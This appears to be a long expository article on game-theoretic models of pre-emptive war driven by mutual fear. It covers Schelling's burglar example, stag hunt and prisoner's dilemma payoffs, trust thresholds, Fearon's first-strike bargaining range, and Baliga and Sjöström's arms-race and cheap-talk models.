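# Game-theoretic models of pre-emptive war caused by mutual fear

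## Striking first out of fear, and the games that represent it

Two states that both prefer peace can still go to war if each believes that the other is about to attack and that striking first is better than striking second. A war that begins this way is called pre-emptive. Since about 1960, economists and political scientists have studied the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They want to know when fear alone can start a war and what could prevent it.

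The best-known illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would prefer to let him. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, and may shoot first. The householder can see this, so he has a reason to shoot before the burglar does, and the burglar can see that too. Each would fire only because he thinks the other will. Schelling was mainly concerned with surprise attack between the United States and the Soviet Union, but he noted that the same problem arises between business partners who could each run off with the firm's money. He and later authors used formal models to examine whether such fears really feed on each other until both sides shoot.

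Hobbes discussed this motive in *Leviathan*, where he gave three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men attack for gain; diffidence, or distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. He thought distrust made attack a sensible policy, writing that there was "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation". In his account, some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and their presence forces others to attack who would happily have lived within modest bounds.

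Historians find it hard to separate fear from greed. For example, Russia wanted control of the Turkish Straits before the Crimean War, and Baliga and Sjöström (2011) point out in *The Hobbesian Trap* that either motive could explain this. A model can represent the two motives with separate numbers, so an analyst can set greed low and see whether fear alone is enough to cause war.

Pre-emptive war also differs from preventive war. A pre-emptive attacker expects to be attacked soon, while a declining state starts a preventive war to avoid the worse terms it expects once its rival has grown stronger, though it may expect years of peace if it waits. Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War has a speech for each kind of reasoning. Envoys from Corcyra told the Athenians that Sparta was already preparing for war out of fear, and that Athens should move first. Envoys from Corinth told the Spartans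 that if they waited they would have to fight Athens when it was stronger. Baliga and Sjöström present both speeches as calls to pre-empt, but the Corinthian argument is mainly preventive.

Statesmen have mixed the two as well. Bismarck once called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", according to the political scientist Robert Jervis in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). But Bismarck also said that no government that regarded war as inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

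### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Game theorists describe a situation like the burglar's with a payoff table, which lists what a player gets from each combination of choices. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a simple table in which each side either holds back or attacks. Each side gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets g and the other side loses l.

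| Own choice | Opponent holds back | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −l |
| Attack | g | 0 |

The numbers measure how much a player values each outcome, and only their relative sizes matter. The kind of game depends on two comparisons. If g is greater than 1, a player would rather attack a peaceful opponent than live in peace with it, which is greed. If l is greater than 0, a player would rather meet an attack with an attack than not fight back, so fear of being attacked can give it a reason to attack.

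| Game | Outcomes from best to worst | Size of g and l | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | mutual restraint; attacking alone; mutual attack; holding back alone | g below 1, l above 0 | hold back | attack |
| Prisoner's dilemma | attacking alone; mutual restraint; mutual attack; holding back alone | g above 1, l above 0 | attack | attack |
| Chicken | attacking alone; mutual restraint; holding back alone; mutual attack | g above 1, l below 0 | attack | hold back |

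The stag hunt, or assurance game, takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which he likes less. As long as the others stay, nobody gains by leaving. But a hunter who doubts the others may leave, because a hare is better than nothing. Jervis lists some reasons for doubt: another hunter may not understand the situation, may fail to control himself when a hare runs past, or may distrust a third member of the group. In Jervis's international version, catching the stag represents cooperation and disarmament, and the hunter left at his post represents a disarmed state among armed ones.

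The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing course alone. Both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack.

In the prisoner's dilemma, attack is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other side does. Jervis writes that the players have "offensive as well as defensive incentives" to abandon cooperation. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, although both sides would prefer mutual restraint. Reassurance is useless here, since a player certain of the other's restraint would attack anyway.

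John Rawls and David Gauthier both read Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that this reading leaves out fear and the people Hobbes describes as content with modest bounds. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, also argues that the main cause of conflict in Hobbes is uncertainty, not egoism.

In chicken, players have a greedy motive to attack but no defensive one. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, give the example of two countries that can each send soldiers to a disputed territory. A country that goes in alone takes control with little loss, but if both go in, they may end up in a war that does more harm than the territory is worth. The game has two equilibria in which neither country randomizes, and in each of them one country goes in and the other stays out. Baliga and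 Sjöström describe chicken as a model of "preemption", in the sense of getting in first so that the opponent backs down. Chicken cannot represent a pre-emptive war that starts from fear, because a player who expects an attack does best to hold back.

The stag hunt is therefore the only one of the three games in which a player attacks if and only if it thinks the other side is likely enough to attack.

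The related term "security dilemma" causes some confusion because writers use it differently. Jervis uses it to mean that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. For instance, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size was a danger to any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use it for a stag hunt in which the players are unsure of each other, and they note that some authors apply it to games of the prisoner's dilemma type. It is clearer to keep the term for Jervis's broader point and to call each game by its own name.

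### The trust threshold

If both states knew for certain that they were in a stag hunt, they would have little reason to fight. The difficulty is that neither can see the other's preferences. Game theorists handle this by giving each player a type, which the player knows and the opponent does not. Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow for two. A security seeker has the stag-hunt preferences in the table above, and an aggressor attacks whatever the other side does. Trust, written t, is the probability that a player gives to the other being a security seeker. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky work with mistrust, which is 1 − t.)

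The matching equilibrium concept is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each type of player, in which each strategy is the best available given the player's beliefs and the others' strategies. Aggressors always attack, so only the security seekers' choice remains to be determined.

Suppose that a security seeker expects other security seekers to hold back. With probability t it faces one of them, and with probability 1 − t it faces an aggressor. Its expected payoffs are:

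- from holding back, t × 1 + (1 − t) × (−l)
- from attacking, t × g + (1 − t) × 0

Holding back is at least as good as attacking when t × (1 − g) is at least as large as (1 − t) × l. Solving for t gives the trust threshold:

t* = l / (l + 1 − g)

A security seeker whose trust is below t* will attack, even though it likes peace best. The formula compares the losses from two possible mistakes. A state loses 1 − g by attacking one that would have kept the peace, and l by holding back against one that attacks. Schelling had already given the same rule in a footnote, comparing the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly holding back.

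Schelling's example has g = 0.5 and l = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. A state that thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is an aggressor does better by holding back, with an expected payoff of 0.7, than by attacking, with an expected payoff of 0.4.

If g stays at 0.5 but l rises to 4, so that a state caught unprepared suffers a disaster, the threshold becomes 4 / 4.5, or about 89%. The same state with the same 20% doubt now expects 0 from holding back and still expects 0.4 from attacking, so it attacks. Any chance above about 11% that the rival is an aggressor is enough to rule out peace, even if the rival is a security seeker and each side thinks the other is very likely to be one.

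Acemoglu and Wolitzky follow the usual practice of calling g the first-strike advantage and l the second-strike disadvantage, both measured against the payoff of 0 from mutual attack. The gap between striking first and being struck first is g + l. Increasing either number raises the threshold, but pre-emption can occur even when the side that moves first gains little. With l at 4, cutting g from 0.5 to 0 lowers the threshold only from 89% to 80%. Raising the value of mutual restraint from 1 to 2, with g at 0.5 and l at 4, lowers it more, from 89% to about 73%.

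Jervis reached a similar view without a formal model. He argued that the security dilemma is driven most by how much a state loses if it holds back while the other attacks, and that a hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat that day is likely to chase the hare even if he trusts his companions. In 1914, he wrote, the armies of both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Nobody believed that moving first gave navies a similar advantage, because submarines, mines and coastal forts protected ships in harbour, and each navy prepared to defend itself. In the model, this means that both sides thought l was large on land but small at sea.

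Peace also requires trust on both sides. In the case with the 89% threshold, suppose state B is certain that state A is a security seeker, but A thinks there is only an 80% chance that B is one. That is below the threshold, so A will attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each side knows how much the other trusts it, so B can work out that A will attack, and B attacks too, even though it is certain of A's preferences.

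### Why the payoffs do not settle the outcome

When trust is above the threshold on both sides, peace and war are both equilibria. If security seekers all expect each other to attack, each is better off attacking, which yields 0, than holding back, which yields −l. This is true even when t is 100% and there are no aggressors. The payoffs and the level of trust can therefore rule out peace but not guarantee it.

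Schaefer and Sohn use this point to criticize the philosopher Michael Moehler, who reads Hobbes's state of nature as an assurance game. They argue that his reading gives "no reason whatsoever to suppose that violent conflict is inevitable", since universal cooperation is also an equilibrium. They add that real people can talk, signal their intentions or move one after the other, all of which would make conflict less likely. The criticism is fair against anyone who derives war from the stag hunt alone, but it has less force against the threshold result, which identifies conditions under which security seekers cannot keep the peace.

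Predicting which equilibrium the players will reach requires a further assumption. Schelling assumed that two players will choose mutual restraint if both can see that it is best for both of them. He admitted that this was doubtful where peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because one side might attack just to be safe.

Another answer is risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when a player has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric game, the test assumes that the opponent is equally likely to attack or hold back. Holding back is then worth (1 − l) / 2 on average, and attacking is worth g / 2. Peace is therefore risk-dominant if g + l is less than 1, and war is if the sum is more than 1. In Schelling's example, g and l are both 0.5, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. With l at 4, war is risk-dominant by a wide margin, even if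 both states know that the other is a security seeker and each would get its best outcome from peace.

Baliga and Sjöström report a formal argument for this test by Carlsson and van Damme, in which players receive slightly inaccurate signals of the payoff table instead of seeing the true one. As the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström doubt that this fits many real conflicts, because almost perfect signals make each side almost sure of the other's payoffs, while rival governments are often very unsure of them. Baliga and Sjöström look instead for conditions under which a large amount of uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium.

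## Fearon's model of first-strike advantage and unenforceable peace

The political scientist James Fearon built a model of pre-emptive war in which two states may be unable to keep the peace even though they understand each other's motives perfectly. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Both sides know this before they fight, so they should both be able to gain by agreeing on how to divide whatever is in dispute. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what prevents such a deal.

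In Fearon's example, two players dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Two states, A and B, divide a disputed territory, with a share x going to A and the rest to B. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them cA and cB, measured in the same units as the territory. War is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both prefer peace whenever x lies between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of the war.

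The result requires that the states do not enjoy gambling and that they can either divide the territory finely or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks they usually can. For instance, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might fail to agree. The first is that they may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. Talking may not help, and a planned first strike makes it even harder to be frank. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance against Russia if it attacked immediately. The Russians expected to win easily, but explaining the plan to them could have spoiled it.

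The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a deal to war, but at least one would gain by breaking the deal, and nobody can enforce it. Fearon classifies pre-emptive war as a commitment problem.

### Two gunslingers without a sheriff

Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, at no risk to himself, but would rather leave him alone than face him in a gunfight. Both would benefit from a deal to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep it, because whoever breaks it first gets what he wants most. These are the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Each man is certain of the other's motives, and they give him reason to fear an attack.

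In many prisoner's dilemmas, players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Under tit-for-tat, for example, each player copies the other's last move, so a player who cheats loses the other's cooperation in the next round. But killing a rival gunslinger removes any chance that he will retaliate, so the prospect of future meetings gives neither man a reason to hold back. The comparison with states is weaker if the victim of a first strike would survive and recover, because the threat of later retaliation might still restrain the attacker.

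### The bargaining range with a first-strike advantage

Writers use "offensive advantage" loosely, and Fearon separates three meanings.

A first-strike advantage might mean that attacking costs less than defending. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning whoever attacks, and that war costs a defender 0.1 but an attacker only 0.03. A will attack only if its share is below 0.47, and B only if A's share is above 0.53. Neither side will attack if A's share is between these values. This range is narrow, but it exists as long as attacking costs something, so there is no commitment problem.

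It might also mean that weapons and tactics make total victory or defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, which can discourage war. One war might leave each side with either 40% or 60% of the territory, while another might give one side all of it, with even odds in both. The average share is 50% either way. But a cautious state that values territory by the square root of its share would accept as little as a guaranteed 49.5% to avoid the first war, and as little as a guaranteed 25% to avoid the second. States that care mainly about survival may therefore have more room to bargain when war is more decisive.

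A commitment problem arises only if a state is more likely to win when it attacks. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and ps its chance if B attacks first, with p in between for a war in which both attack at once. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least pf − cA. If B attacks first, B wins with probability 1 − ps, so B will keep the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − ps − cB. A stable division must therefore satisfy:

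pf − cA ≤ x ≤ ps + cB

The width of this range is cA + cB minus the gap between pf and ps. Once the gap exceeds the combined costs, no division is stable. With both costs at 0.1, the figures are:

| First-strike advantage | pf | ps | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Stable shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
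| Large | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

With the large advantage, each state would need at least 0.55 of the territory to keep the peace, for a total of 1.10, which is more than the whole. Both would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked simultaneously, which is worth only 0.40 to each. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), notes that this result is easy to misread. Because fighting destroys value, both sides always prefer some agreements to war. A large first-strike advantage eliminates only the agreements that both sides would keep.

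Treating the even split as a game connects this model with the stag hunt. The payoffs below are for either state, assuming p is 0.5.

| First-strike advantage | Both hold back | Attacking alone | Both attack | Holding back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | no reason to attack |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | stag hunt |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | prisoner's dilemma |

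If mutual restraint counts as 1 and mutual attack as 0, as in the earlier payoff tables, the moderate advantage gives g = 0.5 and l = 0.5, so the trust threshold is 50%. More generally, if both states have the same cost of war c and moving first raises a state's chance of winning by f, the threshold at an even split is f / c. The bargaining range shrinks by the same fraction. So if the advantage removes 90% of the range, a security seeker needs 90% trust to hold back.

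So a division inside Fearon's range is not necessarily safe. His condition ensures that neither state would attack a rival it expects to remain peaceful. With a moderate first-strike advantage, each would still attack if it thought the other was likely enough to attack.

### July 1914 and the count of pre-emptive wars

Fearon doubted that the extreme case, in which no peace is stable, described real wars well. It would require leaders to believe that one side would attack however they settled their disputes. He found no such reasoning in July 1914, even though European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first. They had already lived at peace with the same military technology. Leaders began to worry about moving first only late in the crisis, and they weighed this against political reasons to wait. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to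 look like the aggressor so that Britain might stay neutral.

Fearon found it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war worse. If a river allowed only one practical border, which gave A 42% of the territory, both states in the example above would accept it when neither had a first-strike advantage. With the moderate advantage, A could get 0.45 by attacking and would no longer keep the peace. A narrow range may also make private information more dangerous. In 1914, according to Fearon, relatively few costly signals (moves that a state unwilling to fight would not have risked) were enough to commit both sides to war. If leaders had believed that defenders had the advantage, states could have sent more such signals before bargaining broke down.

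Fearon considers preventive motives more common than pre-emptive ones. In his model, preventive war is also a commitment problem, because a rising rival cannot credibly promise not to use its new bargaining power later. His main example is German leaders' fear of Russia's military growth before 1914, although he does not think that this fear alone caused the war.

Powell argues that pre-emptive and preventive war share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that makes promises about the future unreliable. A state that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival much as the rival's faster economic growth would.

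Writers on advanced AI sometimes apply Fearon's theory to a "pre-emptive" war to stop a rival from building a superintelligent system. The mechanism they describe is preventive, because the attacker fears what the rival could do once it is stronger rather than an imminent attack.

Wars that clearly began as pre-emption seem to be rare. In a 1995 study, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. One explanation, from a Carnegie Council article that cites his count, is that governments can seldom tell whether an enemy's mobilisation is aggressive or defensive, so they are seldom sure enough of an attack to strike first.

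The count depends on judgements about why leaders attacked, and even the First World War is a disputed case. Some historians, following Fritz Fischer, think German leaders wanted the war.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used a different method and reached a much higher figure. He examined 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and looked for those in which a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate was that 29% of the wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. His databases do not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so he could not separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones. His estimate is compatible with Reiter's if most of these wars were preventive. The method also infers a state's motive for a particular war from its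 general attitude to the status quo, which is a rough guide.

Neither count tests Fearon's more modest claim that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If the advantage did only that, a historian might well list the war under another cause.

### Whether fear can feed on itself

So far, the first-strike advantage alone has explained war, and neither side's fear has grown in response to the other's. Schelling tried to find out whether fears like those of his householder and burglar could build on each other between two rational players.

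He first considered a series of probabilities: the chance that the other player wants to attack, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. This approach failed because each new layer needed a separate guess, and nothing in the situation supplied one.

He then tried a game in which each player has a known probability, P, of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war. The payoffs are again 1 for peace and 0 for mutual attack, with g and l both equal to h. Suppose h is 0.5 and P is 20% for both players. If the other player plans to hold back, planning to hold back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.40, so both hold back. If P is 80% for both, planning to hold back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack.

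The limit is P = 1 − h, or 50% here, which matches the trust threshold for the same payoffs. As in the earlier model, both players attack if either player's P is above the limit.

Schelling had been looking for a "multiplier", by which mutual fear would turn a small risk of attack into a larger one, but he didn't find one in this game. The risk that a player attacks stays at its original 20% below the limit, however much the two worry about each other, and war is certain above it.

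Letting the players move in turn did not change this, although the original risks could build up over time. If a rival has a 10% chance of attacking by mistake on each turn, the total risk is 47% over six turns and 52% over seven. With h at 0.5, a player should wait if facing six such turns but attack immediately if facing seven.

Fear did compound when Schelling changed how the players decide. A householder who is more likely to shoot when nervous frightens the burglar, whose nervousness then frightens the householder. Something similar can happen when a government decides by vote, if the members need different amounts of evidence before they favour an attack and chance affects who turns up.

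His most developed example is an unreliable warning system. Its operators can mistake seagulls for enemy aircraft or the reverse, and reducing one error usually increases the other. When a state becomes more afraid of a surprise attack, it tells its operators to act on weaker evidence. This makes the state more likely to attack in response to a false alarm, which can give the other state a reason to act on weaker evidence too. The risk of war rises even though both states are acting rationally.

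Both sides would be safer with less sensitive warning systems. If they were alike, could enforce a deal, and valued a successful surprise attack less than peace, their best deal would be to have no warning systems. But neither can easily observe how much evidence the other requires before it acts. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's system, so that the other side would be less afraid and make fewer mistakes.

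Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions that together make a nuclear crisis completely stable, meaning that the chance of a general nuclear exchange is zero, even though striking first brings an advantage. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that affect stability.

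In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book on nuclear deterrence, Powell then dropped the assumption that there are only two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis is still completely stable if the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than (M − 1) / M. This threshold is about 67% for three powers and 80% for five, so the condition is harder to meet as the number of powers grows.

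Only one power can strike first, so their chances of doing so add up to at most 1. If the powers agree on these chances, at least one of them faces a chance of (M − 1) / M or less that another will strike before it. That power will wait, and the same reasoning then applies to the others. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, proves that when a player cannot know who else is present, any argument for striking first that assumes nothing about unseen players fails if there is an even chance that one of them acts, unless the player knows that every other course would destroy it.

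Fearon cites Powell's work to argue against the idea that fear feeds on itself, and doubts that a stag hunt could explain a war between two states, because the problem "would seem easily resolved by communication". Powell later argued, much like Schaefer and Sohn, that the stag hunt does little to explain war without a convincing reason why the players would both end up attacking.

Schelling would have agreed with much of this. In a footnote, he observed that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. But he assumed that each knew how likely the other was to shoot regardless. Fearon's objection similarly assumes that both states know they are in a stag hunt. A government that doubts its rival's motives cannot resolve the doubt just by asking, because a rival planning a surprise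 attack would also promise peace.

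## Baliga and Sjöström's model of spreading fear, and what talk can do

Schelling found no multiplier in his basic game, in which both players needed the same level of trust to hold back. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström found one by letting states differ in how reluctant they are to arm. In their model, a very small chance that the rival is an aggressor can lead every state to arm, even the most reluctant. They also showed that talk can prevent most of these arms races, even though states are free to lie.

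### How fear spreads

Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building has a cost, c, which may be political or moral as well as financial. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's. A state that arms alone gains μ, and a state that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses d.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −d |
| Arm | μ − c | −c |

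A state with c below μ is an aggressor, because it arms no matter what its rival does. The others are security seekers. Baliga and Sjöström assume that c is always less than d, so every state prefers to arm if its rival does.

If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it does better by arming when

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

A state holds back only if it believes the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least (d − c) / (d − μ). If d is 10 and μ is 0.1, this threshold is 20% for a state whose cost c is 8, 61% for a cost of 4, and 99% for a cost of 0.2.

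Suppose that c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 8. Only 1.25% of states are aggressors, those with costs below 0.10. But this gives any state that holds back a 1.25% chance of losing 10, so states with costs up to 0.22 do better by arming. Now 2.8% of states will arm, which gives those with costs up to 0.38 a reason to arm as well. The cutoff then rises to 0.57, 0.80 and 1.09, by a larger amount each time. The fourteenth cutoff is 7.90 and the next is above 8, so everyone arms. These are all steps in each government's reasoning about the other, and no one has built anything while the cutoff rises.

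Whether the process runs to the end depends on how common each level of cost is. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost of arming is at most c. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that F(c)d is at least c for every possible c. This means that if a state expects every state with a lower cost to arm, its expected loss from holding back is at least its own cost of arming. The example meets the condition because F(c)d is 1.25c.

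Their first theorem states that if the condition holds, everyone arms in the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium for any μ above zero. To see why, suppose the process stopped at some cutoff below the highest cost. A state at the cutoff would be indifferent, so its cost c would equal (1 − F(c))μ + F(c)d. That is more than F(c)d, which contradicts the condition. If the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some states hold back.

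For instance, suppose F(c) = (c/8)², so that low-cost states are rare. One equilibrium then has a cutoff near 0.10, and only about one state in 6,200 arms, although everyone arming is also still an equilibrium. Aggressors are much rarer here than in the first example, but fear can remain limited even when they are more common. Raising μ to 1 makes 1.6% of states aggressors, more than in the first example, and there is still an equilibrium in which only 2.3% arm. Fear spreads easily only if there are enough states with costs just above each cutoff to frighten the next group.

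Each side must therefore be very unsure of the other's costs. If almost all states had costs close to 4, states with lower costs would be too rare to frighten the rest. The uncertainty must also be mutual. If state B's cost were public in the first example, there would be an equilibrium in which B holds back whenever its cost is at least 0.22, which happens 97% of the time. State A would then hold back too, unless it was an aggressor.

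The result also depends on the assumption that every state prefers arming to being caught unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström later examined what happens without it. If costs run from 0 to 12 instead of 0 to 8, one state in six would never arm, the cutoff stops at 0.57, and the share of states that arm falls from 100% to under 5%. They describe a benign spiral that works against the fearful one, in which states that will certainly hold back reassure those that are almost as reluctant to arm, whose restraint reassures others. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the range of costs, which would be hard to measure for real governments.

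### How cheap talk can stop the spread

Each state can now send a message before it decides. This is cheap talk, since the messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that credible communication is especially difficult in a stag hunt, because each player wants the other to hold back, whether or not he plans to do so himself.

This objection rules out the simplest scheme, in which tough states say "Hawk" and peaceful ones say "Dove". A state that said "Hawk" would put its rival on guard, so aggressors would prefer to say "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the multiplier condition holds, any equilibrium of this kind ends with everyone arming.

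Their solution relies on a second motive. Every state wants its rival to hold back, but a security seeker also wants to know what its rival will do, so that it can do the same. States with fairly low costs value this knowledge most. Aggressors have no use for it, and states with high costs will take some risk to avoid arming. In the first example, one equilibrium divides states into three groups:

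| Group | Cost of arming | Share of states | Message | When it arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 1.20 | 15% | Dove | always |
| Fairly tough | 1.20 to 1.72 | 7% | Hawk | unless both say "Hawk" |
| Normal | above 1.72 | 78% | Dove | unless both say "Dove" |

Each pair of messages leads to a different outcome:

- If both say "Hawk", both hold back. Aggressors never say "Hawk", so each state knows that its rival is a security seeker.
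- If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm, because each expects the other to.
- If both say "Dove", normal states hold back and very tough ones arm.

After two "Dove" messages, a normal state still sees a 16% chance that its rival is very tough. At that risk, any state with a cost below about 1.69 would arm. But the states with costs between 1.20 and 1.72 have all said "Hawk", so no state that said "Dove" arms out of fear.

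The table below gives the expected payoffs for one state from each group. None of them would gain by imitating another group.

| Cost of arming | Say "Hawk" | Say "Dove" and always arm | Say "Dove" and hold back if the rival says "Dove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (very tough) | −0.47 | **−0.42** | −1.53 |
| 1.5 (fairly tough) | **−1.40** | −1.42 | −1.59 |
| 4 (normal) | −3.74 | −3.92 | **−1.76** |

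A very tough state says "Dove" because this gives it a 78% chance of arming against an unarmed rival, compared with 7% if it says "Hawk". A normal state says "Dove" because "Hawk" would usually lead to an arms race. A fairly tough state has too low a cost of arming to risk staying unarmed against a rival that says "Dove" but whose type it doesn't know. By saying "Hawk", it at least avoids the cost of arming when it meets another fairly tough state.

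Without talk, both states in this example always arm. With talk, both hold back about 62% of the time, both arm about 14% of the time, and in the remaining cases a very tough state arms alone against a normal one. If μ is only 0.01, both hold back about 85% of the time. Baliga and Sjöström's second theorem is that a small enough μ brings the probability that both hold back as close to 100% as desired.

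The theorem does not guarantee that talk will work. There is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and there is another informative equilibrium in which peace results only about half the time when μ is very small. Talk also cannot protect everyone, because aggressors would never reveal themselves. In any equilibrium where an arms race is not certain, aggressors must sometimes arm while their peaceful rivals do not.

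Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the strategies with historical cases. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to talk Germany out of a naval race but was ready to build if Germany refused. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed a naval treaty he did not intend to respect. Their hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later reached arms control agreements with it. Reagan's case fits the model loosely, since a state that says "Hawk" gets peace only if its rival says "Hawk" too.

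### When talk fails or makes matters worse

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) describe a situation in which talk achieves much less. Two countries are unsure whether military technology favours offence, which would put them both in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them both in a stag hunt. Each country has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of which it favours.

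A country attacks if its estimate clearly favours offence. A country with a slightly more reassuring estimate thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is worse than its own. If its trust threshold is above 50%, it attacks too. The same argument applies to each more reassuring estimate in turn, without limit. Both countries attack even if each is certain that they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain of it, because at some further level of "I know that you know" they are no longer certain.

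Acharya and Ramsay prove that letting one country choose from any finite list of messages does not help. They prove the same for giving both countries two messages each when the trust threshold is above 87.5%. They leave open whether richer conversations could work, and they suspect that costly signals often would.

These results are compatible with Baliga and Sjöström's. Talk works in the 2004 model because states with different costs want different things from talking. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, countries differ only in what they have observed, so they lack that reason to send different messages. Acharya and Ramsay think their model suits 1914, when leaders were unsure about military technology, better than the years before the Second World War, when leaders were unsure about Germany's aims. If they are right, talk may have been less useful in 1914, the crisis that writers on pre-emptive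 war cite most often.

An outsider's talk can start a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who wants A to be aggressive and knows its leader's type. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which helped to set off the Second Intifada. In the model, the extremist provokes country B only when A's leader would otherwise hold back but can be frightened into aggression by B's reaction. Neither side can safely ignore the provocation, because each expects the other to respond. The extremist's silence is also harmful, because it suggests that A's leader may already be aggressive.

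Baliga and Sjöström's later games also cast doubt on two common remedies, democracy and weapons inspections. When democratic leaders need the support of a typical citizen who fears attack but does not want war, two democracies tend to be peaceful with each other. But a democratic leader reacts more aggressively than a dictator to a growing foreign threat, because voters would punish weakness. With inspections, a small country may face a powerful one that is either fearful, and would attack if it found weapons, or greedy, and would attack if it found none. If the small country cannot tell which, keeping its arsenal secret may prevent an attack that inspections would provoke.

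### From arming to attacking

Baliga and Sjöström say their game can be read as a choice between attacking and holding back, with μ as the gain from striking first. Their results about talk hold only if this gain is small. If μ were 4 in the first example, half of all states would be aggressors. If the gain is large enough, both sides are probably in a prisoner's dilemma and talk is useless. Talk does not prevent Schelling's false alarms either, because they come from faulty warning systems, not from doubts about motives.

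The 2004 model also leaves out deterrence. Baliga and Sjöström assume that conflict comes from distrust, but acknowledge that an arms race might prevent a war by making it too costly. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) study distrust and deterrence together. Two groups choose between peace and attack in each period, and peace continues until someone attacks. Let V be the value of permanent peace, F the payoff from a surprise attack, W the payoff from a simultaneous attack and S the payoff from suffering a surprise attack.

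If both groups know all these values, peace is possible whenever F is no greater than V. If they have slightly different private estimates of the benefits of peace, it is possible only when

(F − V) + (W − S) < 0

The first bracket is the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, and the second is the gain from attacking a rival that also attacks. This is the risk-dominance test, applied to groups that expect peace to last if nobody attacks now.

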